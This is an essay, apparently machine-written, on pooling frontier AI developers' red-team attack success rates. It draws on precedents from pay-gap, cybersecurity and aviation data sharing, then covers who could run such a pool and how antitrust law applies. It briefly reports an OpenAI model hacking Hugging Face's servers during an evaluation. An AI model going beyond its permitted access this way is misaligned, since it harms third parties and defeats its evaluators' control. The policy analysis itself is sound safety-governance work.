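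The researchers added noise to the published tables, so that each count has a 95% chance of being within 45 of the number in their data. That makes little difference to most statistics about 760,000 employees, but the same noise would make a total of 140 successful attacks much less useful. They also avoided comparing consecutive years, because they hadn't tracked whether the same employers filed in both years.

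Making participation compulsory didn't produce complete data either. The usable forms in 2026 covered about 37% of the relevant workforce. An employer that breaks the law gets a warning for the first offence and a fine of at most $500 for the second.

### Security failures at seven companies

MIT's SCRAM (Secure Cyber Risk Aggregation and Measurement) is a closer precedent because the participants pooled data on their own security failures. Companies hide such failures for much the same reasons that AI developers hide successful attacks. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) cites a review that found a serious lack of data on rare but costly cyberattacks, partly because many organisations don't share information about breaches.

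De Castro, Lo and colleagues, who designed the platform, described it in *SCRAM* (2020). Lo had earlier helped to devise the masked totals for banks. Seven large companies took part, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in annual revenue, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. They described their defences using a published list of nearly 200 security measures, and entered their losses from 50 security incidents and which defences had failed each time. Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most* adds that the losses covered two years and that the researchers chose large companies partly because their staff could help to design the questions.

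SCRAM uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each company has its own key, and nobody can decrypt anything until every company has used its key. The companies agree to decrypt only the final result, so two organisations can't expose the inputs by colluding, as the university and the council could in Boston. But any company can block the result by withholding its key. In a pool of AI developers, D could do this at the last moment, though it would have to decide before seeing the total.

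*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022), which presents a rival system, calls SCRAM a relatively simple prototype. Participants had to enter data by hand on computers with no network connection, and one company submitted data in the wrong format. The system computed only counts and sums. The paper still accepts that SCRAM showed how encrypted data could yield simple but relevant statistics. Additive masks could have produced the same sums.

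Three kinds of failure each cost the group more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate through unauthorised network ports, and managing security logs badly. The result for ports was the most surprising, because every company said it already blocked unauthorised ones. The researchers found this problem only because they asked about losses as well as defences.

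AI developers could copy this design. For each safeguard on an agreed list, such as a filter that checks a model's answers, they could enter whether they use it and how many successful attacks got past it. Engineers would learn more from the totals for each safeguard than from the figure of 140. But in the result for ports, the total revealed every participant's answer.

The pool's small size also limited what the researchers could learn from it. With 50 incidents and nearly 200 defences, a single incident could account for most of a total. The researchers said a larger sample would be less likely to reveal the size of one loss, and Magrefty later found that the platform's totals did leak information about individual companies. The researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies so they could put a dollar figure on the risk of a particular defence failing. Data from seven companies was enough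 to identify expensive failures but not to calculate that figure. A pool of AI developers may never be that large, because there may never be 70 developers of the most advanced models.

Many other companies were interested but wanted to see the first results before contributing. When companies wait like this, the founding members are left with the smallest pool, and therefore the least protection, when nobody knows yet whether the results will be useful.

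### Airlines and a trusted third party

US airlines have pooled safety data on a much larger scale without hiding it from the organisation that analyses it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and the industry launched the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS) in October 2007, according to ASIAS. The FAA chose MITRE to run the data sharing and analysis. MITRE is a non-profit that operates research centres for the US government, and the NBAA, a business aviation association, says this role makes it a trusted third party for operators worried about privacy.

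Airlines and other operators supply digital flight data and safety reports from crews and maintenance staff. MITRE keeps this data in a form that doesn't identify its source, and analysts combine it with weather, air traffic and other records. ASIAS's *About* describes combining safety reports with flight-recorder and surveillance data to give a complete account of a flight.

Operators are more willing to contribute because ASIAS promises to remove identifying details, such as names in safety reports, and to use the data for safety, not punishment. Agreements with participating operators govern the use of private data. Industry also has a say in how the programme works, since an NBAA vice president sat on its executive board in 2019, according to the NBAA (2019).

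Membership has grown, especially among operators of business aircraft. *Peripheral Vision* (Rosenkrans, 2015) listed 45 airlines and 15 business operators. About three years later, *NBAA Encourages Members to Participate in Safety Data Sharing* (Mark) listed 47 airlines, 88 business operators and 12 universities. Trust in a third party also took time to build. The people recruiting the business operators told Rosenkrans that the operators' willingness to join went back to work on pooling flight data some 15 years earlier.

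McCollum's MITRE article *Pioneering Partnership Celebrates 15 Years of Advancing Aviation Safety* credits the programme with helping to improve US aviation safety dramatically. MITRE is praising its own work, and a general improvement in safety doesn't show how much the programme contributed. The programme's growth is better evidence that operators find it worthwhile. Several Asia-Pacific governments and airlines started a similar project in 2017 with MITRE's support, according to MITRE's *Asia Pacific Nations Collaborate to Improve Aviation Safety*.

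An organisation that holds the records can investigate questions that nobody had thought of when the data came in. The Boston council has to decide on its questions before each round, and it can't go back to the payrolls if a total looks odd. ASIAS also supports a confidential industry meeting twice a year, where members share specific safety problems, much as members of the Frontier Model Forum share jailbreaks.

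### Comparing the four pools

| | Boston | Massachusetts | SCRAM | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 69–134 employers in the rounds listed above | 1,526 forms used in 2026 | Seven companies | 47 airlines, 88 business operators and 12 universities by about 2018 |
| Who defined the measure | The council, using federal job categories | The federal government | The researchers and companies, using a published list of defences | The FAA and industry |
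| Who checked the inputs | The employers, with warnings from the software | Researchers who could read the forms | The companies | Analysts can compare several records of a flight |
| What came out | Average pay by sex, race and job | Noisy counts of employees by sex, race and job | The costliest failures | Analyses of safety trends and risks |
| Repeated? | About every two years | Annually | The researchers planned larger rounds | Continuous since 2007 |

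The pools that hid inputs from the analysts left most of the checking to the participants. In Massachusetts and ASIAS, the analysts have records they can compare or correct, but the participants have to trust someone with them. None of the four pools combined strong secrecy with an independent check on every input.

### Lessons for five to ten developers

Masks could make it easier to find an organisation willing to run a pool. A university or institute that collected the developers' transcripts would become a target for hackers and lawyers. One that received only masked counts would face much less risk, and the Boston case suggests that this can determine whether any organisation agrees to run the pool. The developers' lawyers would probably still want contracts, so the organisers should have an agreement against collusion ready before they ask for data.

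The developers' technical skill also won't necessarily make approval quick. Their engineers could understand additive masks in an afternoon, but the Boston researchers spent much of their time with lawyers and executives. A simple protocol that a lawyer can follow on a whiteboard may get approval sooner than a more powerful one.

Himmelsbach and colleagues report that the Boston developers recommend starting with a small pilot that uses either invented data or a few participants. AI developers could begin with results that are already public, since anyone could then check the total. That would test the software and the definitions, but not the developers' willingness to share private results. The first private round would have to produce something useful with perhaps five members, because others may wait to see the result before joining.

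The Boston system also required at least five contributors to compute a result, so A, B, C and D would be one short. Even with a fifth member, a total would protect each developer far less than it would an employer in a group of 69.

Simple mistakes also matter more in a small pool. If D entered 19 instead of 91, the total would be 68 and the joint rate 1.7%, which looks plausible. Lapets and colleagues warn that errors are harder to detect after masked data is collected, so their software highlights suspicious entries before an employer submits them. A form for AI developers could reject a count that exceeds the number of attempts. It could also ask D to confirm a count far below last quarter's, provided the comparison happened on D's own computer. Letting D correct its entry until a fixed deadline would also help.

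A successful voluntary pool might also lead to compulsory reporting. Boston University's *From Data to Policy* (2025) traces the Massachusetts law partly to the city's 2023 results and support from employers. A developer worried about regulation could see that as a reason to stay out of a pool, although the law requires little more than a copy of an existing form.

### Why red-team results are harder to pool

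Employers need accurate payroll records to pay their staff and taxes, whether or not anyone studies the pay gap, and an auditor can compare those records with bank payments and tax returns. D's count of 91, however, exists only because D ran a test and graded the answers itself.

Payrolls are also all measured in dollars, whereas developers have no common definition of a successful attack. The Boston study still had trouble with job categories. Its "Professional" group included both teachers and physicians, and the council warned that its sample probably had too many women in lower-paid professions, which could make the pay gap look slightly larger than it was across the city. A category such as "harmful answer" could distort an attack success rate much more than these broad job categories can distort an average salary.

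The companies in SCRAM had a standard list of defences and could express their losses in dollars. Outside attackers caused those losses, although a company might overlook an incident or misjudge its cost. In red-teaming, the developer chooses the attackers, how long they work and when they stop. D can lower its 6.1% by hiring less skilled testers, and a developer that searches harder for dangerous behaviour may look worse.

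Airlines have less control over what their flight recorders capture than the developers in the example have over their red-team records. Analysts can check a pilot's report against the recorder's data, but the developers have no independent recording of their tests. Removing names also protects an airline better than it would protect a developer, because many airlines fly the same types of aircraft. Each developer tests its own model, and a transcript's style or the product features it mentions could reveal which model produced it.

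## Which institution could run a pool, and what competition law allows

Cryptography can replace the dealer, but an institution still has to run the pool. Masks may make it easier to find a willing one, as they did in Boston, but it would still have many decisions to make. The developers' lawyers would first want to know whether competition law lets rivals pool their results.

### The work that remains

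Whichever protocol the developers choose, someone has to do six things:

1. **Fix the evaluation.** Someone has to choose the prompts, the number of tries, the grader and the cutoff, and keep the prompts away from the developers until the test.
2. **Admit members.** If the list includes shell companies, a coordinator can isolate D's count. If it leaves out a real competitor, the pool starts to look like a club.
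3. **Vouch for keys.** Each developer needs to know that the public keys it receives belong to the right companies. This is a small job with four members and a bigger one with 20.
4. **Audit inputs.** Someone has to be able to look at D's transcripts and find out whether its 9 should have been 91.
5. **Choose what to release.** A histogram or a chi-square total makes the 140 more informative, but also makes it easier to work out who contributed what.
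6. **Act on a bad result.** If the joint rate jumps from 3.5% to 7%, someone has to find out why and perhaps stop a product from going on sale.

These duties suit different institutions. Writing a good test requires expertise. Auditing D requires D's permission or a legal order, and only the developer or a state can hold back a product.

Even the test is a substantial project. Gekker and colleagues consulted experts, who ranked specifications for first-rate red-teaming as the field's second most cost-effective priority. Some of the paper's authors work for a company that sells red-teaming, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation.

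### The candidates

| Candidate | Independent of the developers? | What could a state make it do? | Can it design and run a test? | Can it audit inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | No, the developers are its members | Hand over what it holds | Yes, with its members' staff | Only if members agree |
| Government institute (CAISI, the UK's AI Security Institute) | Yes, but not of its own government | Pass results to officials who can restrict models | Yes | By agreement, unless a law compels developers |
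| Non-profit evaluator (METR, AVERI) | Mostly, though it needs them for access | Hand over what it holds | Yes | As far as its contracts allow |
| Benchmark group (MLCommons) | Partly, as an industry group | Hand over what it holds | Yes, and it already keeps unreleased prompts | Probably not without new staff and contracts |
| Cloud company that builds models (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | No, it competes with them | Hand over what it holds | Yes, and it has the enclaves | Only what runs on its machines |

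The Frontier Model Forum could start a pool soonest. Its members have already signed a sharing agreement, and the Forum says they may use what they receive to improve benchmarks and red-teaming. But its members would be checking each other through a body they control. The Forum also lacks some important developers, since neither SpaceXAI nor any start-up belongs to it, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Outsiders would have trouble judging how well it ran a pool. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) reports that the Forum has published very few details of how its members share information.

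Non-profit evaluators have the skills to run a pool and don't sell models. But they need developers' permission to work, and a developer can redact their evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's. An evaluator that ran a pool could insist on publishing the total whatever it was, but it couldn't stop D from leaving before the next round.

MLCommons supplied unreleased prompts for the enclave pilot, so it could probably set the evaluation better than the other candidates, but it has less experience questioning a large company's records. A cloud company that also builds models has the hardware for enclaves but is otherwise a weak candidate, because its rivals would have to rely on a competitor's machine to protect them from competitors.

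The developers could divide the duties among several organisations. MLCommons could write the test, a university or METR could collect the masked counts and publish the total, and a separate auditor could inspect records. No organisation would then hold both the prompts and the results. But they would all depend on the developers' consent, and could do little about a bad result except announce it.

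Masks also give less protection against an organisation that knows the models well. An institute that has tested the models of A, B and C may have a fair idea of their counts, and can subtract them from the total of 140 to estimate D's.

### A state that can stop a release

Government institutes already test unreleased models and don't sell models of their own. Developers may still hesitate to let an institute run a pool, because other parts of the government could act on the result.

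In 2026 the US government showed that it could restrict the most capable models. It put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because of concerns about their capabilities, according to Just Security. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. An executive order also called for a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. The order describes this review as voluntary, but a company that has just seen a rival's products become unavailable for 18 days may not feel free to refuse. CAISI, the US institute, is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers most controls on technology exports.

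Suppose CAISI ran the pool and the joint rate rose to 7%. Officials would want to know which model was responsible. They could ask each developer for its records, and a developer that refused would draw attention to itself. In a state-run pool, masks protect D from its rivals and from anyone who hacks the coordinator, but they give it little protection from the state, so D would have a strong reason to enter 9 instead of 91.

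On the other hand, only a public authority can make D open its records when D doesn't want to, whereas D can throw out a private auditor. The authority's power over D might tempt D to lie, but the authority could also use that power to expose the lie.

California may offer a way to separate the two. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recent state laws on checking AI companies. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), which analyses an earlier version of the bill, describes minimum standards for any AI audit done under a state law. Under laws like these, the state could license the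 auditors and leave the pool in private hands. An auditor would then see D's 91, but the official who can block D's next model would see only 140.

However, the state can't currently order such an audit just because a developer has joined a pool. In November 2026 an official report recommended that California require independent testing at every stage of a model's development and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the state adopted both recommendations, auditors would have firmer legal backing and developers would have more to fear from their findings.

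### When an authority reads the reports

A state can also produce joint statistics without cryptography by collecting individual reports and publishing a summary. California is about to do this for AI safety incidents under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53).

The section of California law on incidents, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a developer of frontier models to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can't obtain the reports under the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's official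 register of reports lists the first one as due that day, in the entry *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The office has some checks that a masked pool lacks. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a developer can't hide one just by not reporting it. A developer can amend its report if it learns more. Officials can compare two reports and notice that the companies used the same word for different things, as the researchers in Massachusetts did with workforce forms.

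In exchange, the developers can't keep the contents of their reports secret from the state. California's Office of Emergency Services or attorney general may also pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security.

The annual summary has the same problem as the total of 140, because there are so few frontier developers. The section bars the office from publishing trade secrets but sets no minimum number of contributors. If the summary mentioned an unusual incident, anyone who followed the news might be able to name the company.

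The law also doesn't collect the numbers a pool needs. It covers incidents, so D wouldn't normally have to report 91 successful attacks by its own testers. Even some serious events fall outside it. Just Security mentions an OpenAI model that hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to this hack.

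The law also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the models they use internally, normally every three months, according to *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* from Cal OES, the state's emergency services office. These summaries are closer to evaluation results, but the annual report has to cover only incidents, so the public may never see a joint figure based on the assessments.

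*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others (2026), describes California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own safety practices and gives the government some ways to check their claims. The report recommends that the state strengthen its evaluation system and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists incident reporting as a feature of all three.

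Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act places a comparable duty on developers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk. Felstead summarises the article as a set of requirements for evaluation, mitigation and reporting. Developers report serious incidents to the European AI Office, part of the EU's executive, and these reports are identifiable, as they are under California's law. Article 55 itself doesn't require the Office to publish a joint statistic.

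In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting, because companies would limit what they shared if joining a pool could trigger a duty to report. A pool run by a regulator would have this problem from the start, and a private pool would have it if a pooled test revealed something the law required D to report.

### What the antitrust agencies used to promise

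A pool is an agreement among rivals to exchange information about their products, a kind of agreement that concerns competition lawyers. In the United States, the main rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts apply it in two ways. They treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever their justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The Department of Justice prosecutes per se violations as crimes, whereas conduct judged under the rule of reason has historically led only to civil cases, according to Mondaq's *FTC Joins DOJ in Withdrawing From Long-Standing Health Care Antitrust Policy Statements*.

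Courts would probably judge a pool that published only a joint rate under the rule of reason. That would be good for the developers, but they couldn't know in advance whether they would win.

For many years companies had a more definite answer. In 1996 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published policy statements for health care, which included a "safety zone" for hospitals that exchanged data on prices and costs. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey that met these conditions:

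- A third party managed it.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five participants contributed to each published statistic, and none of them accounted for more than 25% of it.
- Nobody could identify a participant's figures from the result.

Businesses far outside health care relied on the statements, according to Winston & Strawn's *No More Antitrust Safety Zones Part II*, and the safety zone for price and cost data was especially influential. The Department of Justice withdrew the statements in February 2023, and the FTC followed on 14 July. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Joins DOJ and Withdraws Policy Statements Governing Information Exchanges* (2023) reports that the FTC has since judged information exchanges case by case.

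In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), in a comment to the agencies, notes that the agencies said in their joint statement that they did so partly because the guidelines failed to address technologies such as AI. The agencies published no replacement, but they left in force a 2014 statement that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing legitimate cybersecurity information. The Institute considers the 2014 statement too narrow for AI because it focuses on technical data such as internet addresses and the signatures of known threats.

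In February 2026 the agencies, under new leadership, asked the public what new guidance should contain. The FTC asked about information and data sharing. It set a comment deadline of 24 April, but Williams Mullen's *New Antitrust Collaboration Guidelines Comment Deadline Approaches* gives a later one of 21 May and says that new guidance should follow. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and had apparently not published it by mid-November.

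None of these withdrawals made a pool illegal. The safety zone was only a promise by two agencies not to sue over exchanges that met certain conditions, and exchanges outside it were often lawful. Companies did lose a checklist that their lawyers could use to approve an exchange.

### The four developers under the old rules

The old conditions are still a useful test because the agencies once thought an exchange was harmless if it met them, and A, B, C and D would fail that test.

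Developers could easily hire a third party. The three-month delay would be more awkward. It does little harm to a survey of nurses' wages, but it could make an early warning about an AI model useless. If a developer finished its tests on 31 March, the pool could not use the results until July, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

The pool has four members, one short of the minimum. D's share is also too large, at 1,500 of the 4,000 attempts, or 37.5%. A pool of five members that each made 800 attempts would pass, with each member accounting for 20% of the total.

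But D also supplies 91 of the 140 successes, or 65%. In a pool of five with 800 attempts each, D would still supply about 41% of the successes if its rate stayed the same and the new member's rate was 3%. Adding 16 small companies with three successes each would only reduce D's share from 65% to 48%. The agencies had prices in mind, so it is debatable whether the old limit would have applied to attempts or successes. The reason for the limit applies to both, because a total made up mostly of D's number reveals a lot about D.

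A survey manager who reads the inputs can check each contributor's share before publishing. A masked pool would need a secure comparison to make that check, and also to apply the statistical offices' *p*% rule.

### What masks change

Masks deal well with one concern in competition law, the exchange of sensitive information that a project doesn't need. The Competitive Enterprise Institute quotes Alden Abbott, a former general counsel of the FTC, who includes such exchanges among the features that should put a collaboration outside any safe harbour, a rule that protects those who meet its conditions. The developers need two totals to calculate a joint rate. With masks, those totals are all that anyone receives, although a group that colludes can learn more from them by subtraction.

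A pool that used masks would be easier to defend than one in which the developers emailed each other a spreadsheet, because the developers could show a judge the protocol and explain why one developer couldn't read another's entry.

But competition law prohibits more than sharing sensitive information. Felstead also discusses agreements to restrict output, fix prices and divide up markets. Masks don't make any of these agreements lawful, and a total can help rivals carry them out.

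The total can help developers enforce a secret agreement even though every individual count stays hidden. Suppose the four developers find safeguards expensive and secretly agree to stop improving them. Such agreements tend to collapse because each member is tempted to break them. If B improves its model anyway and its successes fall from 30 to 5, the total drops from 140 to 115. The others can't tell who broke the agreement, but they know somebody did and can start competing again. If B can foresee this, it has less reason to break the agreement.

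A total could weaken competition even without a secret agreement between the developers. Once A knows that its 1.2% is far below the joint rate, it may decide it can spend less on safety.

Pooling results from unreleased models carries another risk. If a quarter's total includes 1,500 attempts on unreleased models, and A, B and C know that none were theirs, they learn that D is preparing a launch. Yet a pool would be most useful for unreleased models. Felstead suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have limited their joint exercise in 2025 to released models partly because they feared regulators' scrutiny. This is a guess about their motives, but it fits their lawyers' general caution.

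The greatest legal risk comes from what the developers agree to do with the result. For example, they might promise each other not to release new models while the joint rate is above 3%. That promise would give the pool a safety purpose, but an antitrust lawyer would see it as an agreement among competitors to restrict output, which courts often treat as illegal per se.

Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) discusses a Supreme Court case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The court rejected this as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act, which assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI developers because the risks are catastrophic and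 fall mostly on outsiders, but a company's lawyers would be unwise to count on that.

Felstead finds a pause easier to defend if each developer signs a separate contract with a shared auditor that runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The risk remains, because one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product. Since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, the risk would largely disappear if a law required developers to stop at a certain threshold.

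A cautious pool would therefore leave the response to a bad result out of its agreement. Each developer would decide for itself what to do about a joint rate of 7%, and a government could impose rules if it had the power. This makes the pool legally safer but also weaker, because no one has promised to act on the result.

### A safe harbour, or cover for collusion?

Supporters of new legal protection argue that uncertainty stops useful work even where the law would allow it. According to an article in Just Security, company lawyers can't authorise researchers to contact their counterparts at other firms directly, because the law isn't clear enough. The article's main example is distillation, in which one company trains a model on the outputs of another's. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law"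 even to discussing how to detect distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it.

New guidance from the agencies would help only partly, because it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. Companies that lose a private antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage they caused. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026).

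A bipartisan bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, would go further. Two senators and two representatives introduced it on 23 July 2026. It follows a 2015 law that protects companies when they share certain cybersecurity information. The bill would protect companies that share information about six kinds of serious AI risk, including help with biological or nuclear weapons and the loss of human control over AI. It would also cover coordinated delays if the companies notified the Department of Justice first. The Just Security article is by people who developed a similar proposal through the Law Reform Institute, which advised the sponsors and supports the bill.

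A pool that measured jailbreaks for weapons questions would seem to qualify, but one that measured hate speech probably wouldn't. A company that relied on the protection would also have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only to address the listed risks. That could be hard for A if it had advertised that its attack success rate was a third of the industry's.

Opponents of an antitrust exemption fear that companies will use safety as an excuse to stop competing. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about agreements to slow down AI. Most reject an exemption but would welcome guidance. One points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another sees no need to "clutter the law with bespoke exceptions" and suggests that a standards body could handle safety under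 existing rules.

Officials and opponents of monopoly are also critical. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson opposed withdrawing the old guidelines, but he doubts the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out challengers, according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose their own structure for safety talks.

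Most of this argument is about slowing development, and much of it doesn't apply to a pool that only publishes a number, since a joint rate of 3.5% doesn't keep any product off the market. The warning about standards does apply. If A, B, C and D wrote the common test, they could require 10,000 attempts by professional red-teamers, which a start-up couldn't afford, and then tell customers to buy only from members. Abbott's list of disqualifying features includes rules that shut out competitors without a technical or investment-based reason. A pool has a good reason to check that new members are real companies, because invented ones could expose D's result, but a large entrance fee would be much harder to justify.

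For this reason the developers shouldn't control either the test or the list of members. An outside body that wrote the test and admitted any genuine developer would reduce the legal risk and make the result more believable.

### Legal routes that already exist

A pool might not need new legislation from Congress. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of antitrust protection. Miller was writing about joint safety work in general, but a pool of statistics is one of the easier cases.

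One such route is the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. According to Felstead, the Act guarantees that qualifying joint research is judged under the rule of reason and limits damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. Its definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output, which would rule out a joint pause but not a joint rate. The developers could also ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which sets out how the department views their proposed conduct under antitrust law. The FTC has a similar procedure for advisory opinions.

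These routes suit a pool because they were built for formal arrangements, and a pool has a written protocol, a fixed list of members and a timetable. Just Security objects that they don't suit AI security, because the reviews often take months and the Act generally works for formal contracts, whereas researchers who discover a new attack need to call each other the same day. That is a good objection for jailbreaks, but the members of a pool could work on agreeing on a test during the few months they wait for a letter.

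A letter wouldn't protect the developers from private plaintiffs or state attorneys general, which is a reason to use the Act as well. The letter would cover only the conduct they had described. If they later wanted to publish a developer's individual rate, or to act together when the joint rate rose, they would have to request another letter.
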